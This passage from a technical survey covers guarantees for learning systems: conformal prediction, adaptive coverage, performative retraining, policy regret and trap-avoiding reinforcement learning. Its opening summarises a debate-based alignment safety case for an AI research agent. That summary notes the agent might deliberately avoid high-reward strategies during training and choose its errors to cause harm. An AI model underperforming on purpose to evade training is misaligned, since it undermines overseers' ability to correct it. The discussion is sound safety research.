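*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea in a proposed argument that an AI research agent inside an AI company would be safe. The agent learns by debating a copy of itself before a simulated human judge. It then works in an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each task. During deployment, the company continues to score every action through debate and retrains the agent at regular intervals to keep its error rate below a chosen limit. Since nobody can tell which errors remain, the argument assumes the agent chooses each one to do as much harm as possible.

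Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case this way. One missing part is evidence that the agent isn't avoiding high-reward strategies during training, since training cannot reinforce behaviour the agent never tries. Online training also cannot protect a high-stakes deployment, because a few errors could do great harm before the next update.

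## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A regret bound limits a learner's total errors, but it does little to help a customer decide how far to trust one answer. The bank could give the customer a *prediction set* of several candidate answers, such as every number of days from 17 to 43, and guarantee how often such sets contain the true answer, which is called their *coverage*. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the main method, *conformal prediction*, starting in the late 1990s. It works with any model and requires only that the data be exchangeable.

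### Ten calibration scores

Suppose a model predicts how many days the bank will need to settle a disputed payment, and the owner wants ranges that contain the true number at least 80% of the time. The simplest version of the method, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Train the model, keeping ten settled disputes out of the training data.
2. Give each of the ten a *score*, here the number of days by which the prediction was wrong. Suppose the scores, in order, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 and 21.
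3. Multiply 11, one more than the number of scores, by 0.8 and round up to get 9. The threshold is the ninth smallest score, which is 13.
4. For a new dispute, include every answer that would have a score of at most 13. If the model predicts 30 days, the set runs from 17 to 43 days.

This works because, if the new dispute and the other ten are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven. It is at most 13 exactly when it is among the nine smallest. The set therefore contains the true answer with probability 9/11, or about 82%, and ties can only raise this. A bad model has larger scores and so wider sets, but the coverage is the same.

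The extra one in step 3 matters when there are few scores. The eighth smallest score covers 80% of the ten old disputes, but it would cover a new dispute with probability only 8/11, or 73%. For 90% coverage, the owner has to use the largest of the ten scores. For 95%, the owner needs at least 19 scores, because ten are too few to exclude any answer.

The 82% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new disputes. If disputes are i.i.d. and scores never tie, there is a 15% chance that ten scores will give a threshold that covers fewer than 70% of future disputes. With 1,000 scores, 95% of calibration sets would give coverage between about 77.5% and 82.5%.

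The rank argument also extends to some known shifts. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe the argument as seeing all the cases in a bag without knowing which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's chance is proportional to its weight. With the weights from the August example, a foreign dispute would be six times as likely as a domestic one to be the new case. If these chances are wrong, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and actual distributions of the whole dataset. Small errors in many cases can therefore add up.

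### Coverage for each person or group

Average coverage, like an average error rate, can hide complete failure for a small group. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, sets that contain only "genuine" for every payment have 99.5% coverage and miss every fraud. The owner can prevent this by calibrating each label separately, so that the set includes "fraudulent" unless the payment looks unusual compared with past frauds. The 50 frauds in the screener's test are enough to guarantee 98% coverage for fraudulent payments.

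This works for any group that the owner defines in advance, provided it has enough labelled cases. But twenty yes-or-no details about a payment define more than a million groups, and each group needs at least nine labelled cases for 90% coverage.

Coverage can also fall below the guaranteed level among the prediction sets that people act on. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, consider a classifier with two labels whose user acts only on sets containing a single label. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses occur in the other sets. If half the sets contain both labels, an overall miss rate of 10% means a miss rate of 20% among the rest.

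*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual given all the details of that person's case. If the details vary continuously, so that no exact combination ever repeats, and the answer can be any number, a method with this guarantee must output an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time.

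The proof changes the distribution in a way that the data is unlikely to reveal. It takes one exact combination of details, x, and any answer, such as a million days, and adds a tiny probability that a dispute has exactly the details x and takes a million days. If this probability is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly contain no such dispute. But every dispute with details x now takes a million days, so the method has to include that answer for x at least 90% of the time. Because the method cannot reliably distinguish this distribution from the original one, it must include a million days for x about as often under the original. The same argument applies to every other answer.

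A well-behaved real distribution doesn't help, because a method could give narrow ranges for ordinary distributions and wide ones for strange ones only if it could distinguish between them. The owner could assume that settlement times vary smoothly with the details of the case, but would then have to justify that assumption.

### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

A new law could suddenly double the time that disputes take, and the old scores would then be too small. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a method, known as ACI, that needs no assumption about the data. It makes the next set larger after a miss and smaller after a hit. The original version does this by changing the target level. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a version that changes the threshold q directly:

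q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α)

Here e_t is 1 if the set in round t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and a hit lowers it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

Suppose that scores always lie between 0 and B, and that the threshold starts in the same range. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

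q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT)

The threshold cannot move far outside its range. Once it reaches B, the set contains every possible answer, so the next round is a hit and the threshold falls. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty, so the next round is a miss and the threshold rises. The total change is therefore at most B + η in either direction, and the number of misses differs from αT by at most

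(B + η)/η

With B = 1 and η = 0.01, this is 101. Over 10,000 rounds, the sets miss at most 1,101 times instead of 1,000, an excess of about one percentage point. The bound holds for any sequence, even if an adaptive adversary chooses it. The method doesn't have to randomize, because if the adversary keeps causing misses, the sets soon grow to contain every possible outcome.

The bound guarantees much less over short periods. Gibbs and Candès used ACI to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage, and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They showed results for four stocks on which a fixed target level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on these stocks varied no more than if misses had occurred independently with probability 10%. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because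 with their step size of 0.005 it allows up to 202 more misses than the target of 50 in any 500 days, so coverage could have fallen to about 50%.

### Perfect coverage from useless sets

A method can meet the long-run target without looking at any data if it outputs every possible answer for nine rounds, outputs no answer in the tenth, and repeats. Its coverage is exactly 90% after every ten rounds, which is better than ACI's bound, but its sets give no information about the correct answer. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this method as a baseline called the Trivial Predictor.

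A large step size in ACI gives a tighter bound on excess misses, but it also makes the threshold jump, so that some prediction sets are much too large and others much too small. Coverage can then be right on average because the two kinds of error cancel.

One way to rule out useless sets is to limit regret as well. Regret is usually measured with the *quantile loss*. At a 90% target, this loss is 0.1 times the error when the threshold is too high and 0.9 times the error when it is too low. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) considers scores that always equal half the largest possible value. If that value is 1, a fixed threshold of 0.5 has no loss, while a method that includes everything in 90% of rounds and nothing in the rest has a total loss of 900 over 10,000 rounds.

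Low regret does not guarantee coverage, though. If every score is 0.5 and the threshold is always 0.499, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is only 9, but every set misses the true outcome. So the owner also needs a bound on coverage.

Other methods aim for good performance over short periods. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run eight copies of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and give more weight to those that have done well recently. They bound the regret on every interval of a chosen length, 500 rounds in their experiments. The bound grows with how much the ideal level changes during the interval. If the scores have a sufficiently smooth distribution, the bound also limits how far average coverage can be from the target. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction* extends regret bounds to intervals of every length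 at once.

In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues proposed a method that controls coverage within each of several groups and among the rounds that use each threshold. The second condition rules out the nine-in-ten trick, because rounds whose set contains every possible answer have 100% coverage and rounds with an empty set have 0%. The guarantee assumes some smoothness in the scores. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, this method did slightly better than theirs when the distribution stayed fixed, but adapted poorly when it changed. When only certain rounds are selected, such as those with single-label sets, Humbert and colleagues update the threshold only after those rounds, which bounds the error rate among the selected rounds for any sequence.

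The owner can also ask directly for short ranges. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) looks for methods whose coverage stays close to the target while their ranges are on average nearly as short as the best fixed range in hindsight. This is probably the most natural guarantee for a bank that has to show the ranges to customers. But if no short fixed range would have met the coverage target, the method's ranges may be long too.

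### Learning without seeing every answer

ACI also needs to know after every round whether the set contained the true answer. A bank that suggests possible reasons for a dispute may learn the true reason only if it is among them. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, treat each possible threshold as an action in a bandit problem and add a penalty for large sets. In their experiments, the method approached its target coverage with sets of moderate size.

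The proof bounds the excess rate of misses by the average regret plus a remainder, but part of that remainder is the excess rate itself. The bound therefore controls coverage only if that part shrinks over time, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

In the setting of *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner never finds out whether a set it produced contained the true label. It sees the label only in rounds when it asks for it instead of producing a set. ACI's update therefore cannot run in rounds when the learner produces a set, so the bank would have to ask for the label instead in some rounds.

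### Coverage and width on changing data

Two methods with the same long-run guarantee can produce sets of very different sizes. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, point out that most methods don't update old scores when the model changes. After a shift, the threshold still depends on large errors the current model would no longer make. Their method recalculates all the scores in a recent window whenever a new case arrives, then applies ACI as usual.

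The new method was tested on electricity prices and on the share price of the insurer AIG, with 3,000 observations on each side of 15 September 2008, when the share price was collapsing. The target coverage was 90%. When the data changed, the three older methods' coverage dropped sharply and their ranges became much wider, then they gradually recovered. The new method's coverage stayed nearly constant, and its ranges barely widened.

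In a simulation with one abrupt change, ranges based on old scores had 95.5% coverage and an average width of 4.13. With the same regression method and ACI update, recalculating the scores brought coverage to 90.5% and reduced the average width by 30%, to 2.89. The long-run bound doesn't reflect this improvement because it concerns only whether each range contains the true value. The method works only with models whose old errors can be recalculated with little computation, which excludes most large neural networks.

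### The cost of strict long-run coverage

The bank seldom knows in advance whether its data will be i.i.d. or change unpredictably. If they are i.i.d., ordinary split conformal prediction settles on the right threshold, while ACI with a fixed step size keeps moving away from it. Gui and colleagues ask how strictly a method can control coverage on every possible sequence without doing worse on i.i.d. data.

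The miss rate after T rounds must be within κT^(−β) of the target α, for every T. Here κ is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the requirement stricter. Equivalently, the number of misses must stay within κT^(1−β) of αT. At β = 1, the permitted difference is the constant κ; ACI's bound of 101 is also a constant.

To measure the cost on i.i.d. data, they compare a method with an *oracle*, which knows the distribution and covers the true answer with probability exactly 1 − α in every round. The *disagreement* is the number of rounds in which one of the two sets contains the true answer and the other doesn't. For scores with a continuous distribution, they prove that the lowest expected disagreement any method can guarantee grows as

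T^max(1/2, β)

Even with no coverage requirement, a method has to learn the threshold from data, which alone causes about √T disagreements. A coverage requirement with β up to 1/2 leaves that rate unchanged. When β exceeds 1/2, the number of disagreements rises to T^β.

An exact oracle misses independently with probability α in each round, so its number of misses over T rounds has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). At α = 0.1, that is 30 misses over 10,000 rounds and 300 over a million. If β is below 1/2, the permitted difference eventually becomes much larger than these fluctuations, and a method that copies the oracle almost never has to correct its count. The expected number of corrections stays below a constant, however long the method runs.

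If β is above 1/2, the oracle's normal fluctuations would repeatedly exceed the limit. The permitted difference, w, is about T^(1−β). The oracle's count typically takes about w² rounds to drift by w, so T rounds contain about T/w² such drifts. A method that must stay within the limit cannot follow these drifts, and each one forces about w disagreements, for a total of about T/w, or T^β. Even a method that uses the exact distribution would have these disagreements.

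The table gives the rates for a million rounds. It ignores constant factors, so only the relative sizes mean much. The last column is for ACI with steps that shrink over time as t^(−(1−β)), which meets the same requirement:

| β | Permitted difference in misses | Lowest possible disagreement | Disagreement of ACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15,800 | 1,000 | 7,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
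| 0.7 | 63 | 15,800 | 126,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For β strictly between 0 and 1, ACI's disagreement grows as T^((1+β)/2) when the scores have a density bounded above and away from zero. This is always faster than necessary, because each new answer moves the threshold even when the threshold is already close to correct.

Gui and colleagues achieve the best rate with a simple change to split conformal prediction. Their method outputs every possible answer if one more miss would break the upper limit, the empty set if one more hit would break the lower limit, and the ordinary set otherwise. In simulations with 250,000 rounds and 500 repetitions, these interventions barely worsened performance at β = 0.3, and the method disagreed with the oracle less than ACI did at all three values of β tested.

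For an owner who expects mostly stable data, this is a strong argument for choosing β at or just below 1/2. It is much less reassuring if the data do change. If a shift makes the ordinary sets miss every time, then once the count reaches its upper limit, the method will output the set of all possible answers in about nine rounds out of ten and miss in the rest, just like the Trivial Predictor. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative in such conditions.

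### Other losses and language models

In 2022, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended conformal prediction to cases where a miss is not the right measure of harm. Their method, *conformal risk control*, requires a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases when the model becomes more cautious. For example, if a model highlights suspicious payments in each merchant's monthly accounts, the loss could be the share of that month's frauds that it fails to highlight. The model becomes more cautious by highlighting more payments, which never increases this loss.

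With 99 labelled accounts and a target of 10%, the owner adds an imaginary account with the worst possible loss of 1. The owner picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss over all 100 is at most 10%, so the average over the real 99 is at most 9.1%. If the owner could see the new account's true loss and used it in place of the 1, the same rule would pick a setting that is no more cautious. Because the 100 accounts are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new account at that setting would be at most 10%. The setting the owner actually picked is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is also at most 10%.

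Humbert and colleagues extend the online update to any loss between 0 and 1 that is 0 when the prediction set contains every possible outcome and 1 when the set is empty. The threshold rises when the loss exceeds α and falls when the loss is below α.

A language model can give too many possible answers to list in a prediction set. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed splitting each answer into separate claims, giving each claim a confidence score and deleting those below a threshold. For each calibration question, people check the claims and find the lowest threshold at which no false claim remains. These thresholds are the calibration scores, so the rank argument applies again. With ten calibration questions, if the ninth smallest threshold is applied to the answer to a new question, all the remaining claims are correct with probability at least 9/11.

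The exchangeable units are whole questions, together with the model's answers and the human judgments about them, so the claims within one answer can depend on one another in any way. But the new question must come from the same population as the calibration questions. A threshold calibrated on history questions has no guarantee for medical questions, and a new version of the model needs fresh calibration.

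The earlier weaknesses also apply here. An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct, so the owner has to check how much text remains. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the model may still state falsehoods in most of its answers about an obscure disease. In a conversation, the user's next question can depend on the model's last answer, so successive questions are not exchangeable even if different users' conversations are. The owner would have to calibrate on whole conversations and collect new ones whenever a change to the model leads users to ask different things.

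## Guarantees when the system changes the data it later sees

A regret bound holds even when thieves react to the screener's decisions. But it compares the screener with other rules on the payments that arrived while the screener was in use, and different payments would have arrived under a different rule.

### Regret against an opponent who reacts

Suppose a bank decides each day whether to verify suspicious payments by text message or by phone. A gang attacks on any day after the bank used text messages and stays away otherwise. On an attack day, text messages miss 99 frauds and phone calls miss 100. If the bank uses text messages for 100 days, it suffers 99 attacks and misses 9,801 frauds. Phone calls on those same attack days would have missed 9,900, so text messages look like the better method and the bank's regret is zero. But if the bank had used phone calls from the start, it would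 have missed no frauds.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent. If one action always leads the opponent to make every action fail in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it does no worse than its alternatives, because they all look equally bad. They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the learner with the best fixed action used from the beginning. If f_t(x₁, …, x_t) is the loss in round t after actions x₁ to x_t, and the learner's own actions are X₁ to X_T, then

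Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

The second sum in ordinary regret uses f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y), which keeps the learner's real history and changes only the latest action. In the example, the bank's policy regret is 9,801.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the bank has ten verification methods. Whatever algorithm it uses, there is at least a 10% chance that it will choose some particular method first. The adversary picks such a method in advance. If the bank starts with that method, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. If it starts with any other method, it loses nothing. Over a million rounds, the bank's expected loss is at least about 100,000, while using any other method from the start would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero here, because all ten methods have the same loss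 in every round.

This adversary never forgets the bank's first choice. If the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it, Arora and colleagues show that an ordinary learning algorithm can be adapted. The learner keeps each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is more than m, and gives the algorithm only the average loss for the batch. Earlier batches can then affect only the first m rounds of each new one. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

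τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For ten methods and a million rounds, the bound on Exp3's ordinary regret is about 6,800. With the best batch size, the bound on policy regret is about 68,000 if the adversary remembers one earlier action and about 680,000 if it remembers a thousand.

These bounds grow as T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir) proves that an adversary with bounded memory can force T^(2/3) growth even when the learner sees the loss of every action.

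### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Owners often deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest cases. If the model caused the change, the retrained model will change the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study when repeated retraining converges. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

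Suppose the model predicts how many days a disputed payment will take to settle, and staff treat its prediction as a deadline. When the model predicts θ days, disputes take 10 + εθ days on average. Predicting the average gives the lowest mean squared error, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + εθ. With ε = 0.5 and a first prediction of 0, the next predictions are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they approach 20. Each retraining halves the remaining distance, so after ten rounds the prediction is within 0.02 days of 20. With ε = 1.2, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they grow without limit.

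The general theorem uses three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how strongly the data respond. Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
- The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Moving a data point or the parameters by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the slope must rise for each unit the parameters move.

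Repeated retraining converges to a single model if ε is below γ/β. If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their data distributions differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd at any point. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit, the lowest point of the loss moves by at most εβd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1.

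Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the three conditions does not hold. For example, if a bank watches only foreign payments, thieves may switch entirely to domestic ones. After retraining, the bank watches domestic payments instead, the thieves switch back, and the cycle never ends.

The theorem also assumes the owner knows the distribution exactly at each step. With a finite sample, the proof requires ε < γ/(2β). To get within a distance r of the final model, it uses about (1/(εr))^k cases per retraining, where k is the number of values that describe each case. With 20 features, a label, and εr = 0.1, that is 10²¹ cases.

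### Stable models and good models

Retraining converges to a *stable* model, one that does best on the data it produces. A stable model isn't always the best overall, because another model can have a lower loss on the data it would itself produce. In the example of settlement times, 20 days is both stable and best if the spread around the average stays fixed.

Suppose a bank predicts how likely a group of borrowers is to repay late. If it predicted 50% for everyone, 60% would repay late. But the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so each percentage point added to the prediction raises the share who repay late by 0.3 points, and each point subtracted lowers it by the same amount. Repeated retraining settles on a prediction of 64.3%, which matches the share who then repay late, and the average squared error is 0.230. If the bank predicted 75% instead, 67.5% would repay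 late, and the error would fall to 0.225. The 75% prediction is less accurate as a probability, but the higher interest rate it leads to makes late repayment more predictable. A guarantee of low loss on data the system influences therefore doesn't guarantee that borrowers are better off.

A stable model can even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which deploying θ makes every outcome z equal to εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches the stable model, θ = 0. But a deployed model's loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Starting from θ = 10, retraining raises the loss from −25 to −14.1, then to −7.9, and on toward 0.

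Miller and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when ε is below γ/(2β) and the data respond to the model in a suitably regular way, because the loss of a deployed model is then convex. The owner can find the best model by estimating how the data respond and allowing for that response in training. This requires experimenting with different models, some of which will perform worse than the current one.

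Disputes may also take longer for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change by letting a share α of the data come from a distribution that the model cannot affect. The condition for retraining then weakens to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share over time. If half the disputes always average 10 days and the other half respond with ε = 1.2, retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.6θ and approaches 25 instead of diverging.

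If the outside distribution changes, the stable model moves too. In this example, one extra day in the unaffected half raises the stable prediction by 1.25 days. Lee and Zrnic bound the regret against the moving stable model by a constant times its total movement plus the initial distance from it. They still assume a smooth, strongly convex loss and that the data's response is limited and depends only on the current model.

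Regret against the moving best model can also be bounded, provided the loss of a deployed model is convex. For a model with d parameters retrained T times, the bound grows as d√T even when the best model stays the same. Ignoring constants, this is larger than T until T reaches d², so a 20-parameter model retrained every week would need 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, before the bound became useful.

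### Thieves who respond to the screener

*Strategic classification* studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision. Each person chooses the change that maximises benefit minus cost. For example, a thief might reduce a purchase from 520 to 499 euros to stay below a limit. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of their theory, in which the features respond to the screener but the true label stays the same, just as the thief's payment is still fraudulent at 499 euros.

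The convergence theorem plausibly applies to a gang that keeps its purchases just below the limit, because a small change in the limit changes the payments only slightly. It is much less plausible that it applies to a gang that switches to another kind of shop as soon as the first becomes slightly riskier. The screener's 0-or-1 loss doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The owner can train on a smooth, strongly convex substitute, but the theorem then applies to the substitute loss, not the number of errors.

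Online guarantees can also fail. With 1,000 rules, one of them perfect, a majority vote among the rules that had made no errors was wrong at most nine times. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, reports that this method may make infinitely many errors when people respond strategically. Suppose each of the 1,000 rules approves exactly one payment method, different for each rule, and honest customers will switch to whichever method the bank approves. For each method, 999 rules vote to decline, so the majority vote declines every payment, including those from honest customers. But if the bank had used any single rule, honest customers would have switched to the method it approves and been accepted. No rule is therefore charged with an error or removed from the vote, and the bank keeps declining honest customers.

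The survey also describes algorithms whose regret, measured after people respond, is sublinear under restrictions on what those people want and how far they can change their features. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that one of these bounds depends on the data and can become linear in T in adversarial cases. Much of this work assumes that people know the current classifier and respond optimally. But banks keep their screeners secret, so thieves have to learn by trial and error. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines this setting.

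Some field evidence suggests that allowing for these responses helps. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, modelled how hard it is for people to change different behaviours and chose decision rules that remain stable after people respond. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules outperformed rules from standard supervised learning.

For payment fraud, the evidence is less direct. *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection* (2021) describes criminal organisations that often adopt new tactics immediately after a machine-learning system declines their payments. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, say that fraudsters adapt before the labels are complete. Their method uses a language model to look for recent changes in behaviour. On data from a production system, it scored higher than a conventional classifier, even when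 the classifier was periodically retrained. This supports the view that retraining alone can be too slow, but it doesn't separate thieves' reactions to the screener from changes that would have happened anyway. No published field study seems to have measured ε for card thieves, so a bank that relied on the convergence theorem would have to guess the theorem's most important number.

### Acting in an environment with states

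A bank's decisions can also have lasting effects on its customers. *Reinforcement learning* usually models such effects with a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the environment is in one of S states, and the system chooses one of A actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the bank, the state might be whether a customer uses the card daily, occasionally or not at all, and the actions might be to approve, verify or decline a payment.

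Regret in this setting is T times the best possible long-run average reward, minus the total reward the system received. The comparison policy visits the states that its own actions would have led to, so this definition avoids the flaw in ordinary regret.

In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published an influential algorithm called UCRL2. It records how often each action has led from one state to another and uses these counts to find a range of plausible probabilities. It then follows the policy that would earn the most in the most favourable environment within those ranges. If that environment is close to the real one, the policy earns a high reward. Otherwise, the results narrow the ranges. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

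34 · D · S · √(AT ln(T/δ))

Here D is the *diameter* of the environment. For each pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that the algorithm doesn't need to know D.

The diameter D matters because a wrong guess can leave the system in a bad state, and getting back to a good one can take about D steps. If every state can be reached from every other, D is finite. If a customer who leaves the bank never returns, the harm is permanent, so D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

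Even a finite diameter can give a weak bound. With five states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the UCRL2 bound exceeds T for the first 125 million steps. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) lists a later algorithm with a better bound. Its regret grows as √(HSAT), ignoring logarithms, where H is the largest difference that the starting state makes to the best policy's total reward. Since H is never larger than D, this is at most 10,000 over a million steps in the same environment, compared with about 71,000 for DS√(AT), ignoring constants. Another algorithm allows states that every policy eventually leaves for good, but the system must still be able to move between all the others. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) cites a lower bound that grows with √D for every learning algorithm, so some dependence on the diameter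 is unavoidable in the worst case.

Researchers often avoid the diameter by assuming *episodes*. After a fixed number of steps, the environment restarts from the same distribution of initial states, so a mistake can lose at most the reward available in the rest of that episode. This is realistic for a board game or a simulator. At a bank, a new day isn't a full restart, because customers and thieves remember the previous one. Likewise, resetting an AI agent's data centre after each task restores the computers but doesn't undo the agent's effects elsewhere.

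### Weaker conditions on memory

Bounded memory, a finite diameter and resets all limit how long one mistake can affect later losses. Recent work weakens these limits without removing them.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies a learner that sees only part of the environment's state while an opponent adapts to its policies. The algorithm keeps each policy for many episodes but switches early if the data contradict its model of the environment and the opponent. Its policy regret grows as √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The T^(2/3) lower bound doesn't apply because the opponent follows a fixed reaction rule, which the learner can gradually learn.

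The opponent may remember the learner's last m policies or, in an extension, all of them with geometrically declining influence. Arora still assumes that episodes restart, that a short run of observations reveals enough about the hidden state, and that a small change in the learner's policy changes the opponent's response only slightly. A gang that suddenly moves to another bank after such a change would break the last assumption.

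*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines regret against a comparison strategy that can respond to the opponent and change over time. It illustrates the benefit with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both minimise ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, and each receives 0.2 per round. If both start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move (tit-for-tat), each receives 0.6. Tit-for-tat has high ordinary regret but low regret under the new definition.

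Liu and colleagues prove that low regret of this kind is impossible unless the comparison strategy changes slowly and there are limits on how differently it and the opponents can respond to different histories. For their algorithms, they assume that the influence of the past fades exponentially. If two histories end in the same L rounds, the probability of any action after one history can be at most 1/(1 − c^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where c is below 1.

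Their algorithm for a simplified version of this regret, which considers one deviation at a time, requires c to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. This is restrictive. When L is zero, no difference in history can change the probability of an action by more than a factor of 8/7. A tit-for-tat opponent breaks this condition, because a single defection changes its probability of cooperating from one to zero. So does a thief who always stops using a stolen card after one declined payment.

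## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner has to choose between two unmarked doors. One leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other leads to no reward ever again, whatever the learner does next. In another possible world, the doors are swapped. Both worlds look the same until the learner opens a door, so it opens the left one with the same probability p in each. Its chance of choosing the fatal door is p in one world and 1 − p in the other, so it is at least one half in one of them. For any algorithm, the expected regret in that world over a million rounds is therefore at least about 500,000.

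*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds when traps are possible. Trial and error normally works because a learner that picks the wrong door can go back and try the other. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring.

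In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result about agents whose expected future reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment. Such an agent must keep testing every course of action, because in some environments an action becomes rewarding only very late. If it keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually do so with probability 1. Otherwise, such opportunities must stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually also destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever. By the usual standard of optimality, a trapped agent is still behaving optimally, because every policy does equally badly inside a trap.

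### Average risk and total risk

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of a fatal error. The average risk is 1%, but the chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Even an average risk that approaches zero may not make survival likely. If each of T decisions has a risk of 1/√T, both the average risk and the chance of survival approach zero as T grows.

Ordinary regret bounds control only the average. Giving a catastrophe a very large loss doesn't solve this, because the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. With 1,000 fraud rules and a million payments, exponential weights had a regret bound of 1,858 errors. If one catastrophe counts as much as a million ordinary errors, the bound becomes 1,858 catastrophes.

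### Learning from a mentor

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell address this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a *mentor*, such as a doctor supervising an AI surgeon. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe on input x in round t, assuming none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. If m(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and yₜ is the learner's action in round t, then

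Regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

If the mentor would survive with probability 99% and the learner with 97%, the regret is 0.02. The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to approach zero as T grows. The algorithm is given T in advance and is more cautious from the start when T is larger, so meeting this goal doesn't mean that the total risk falls during a run.

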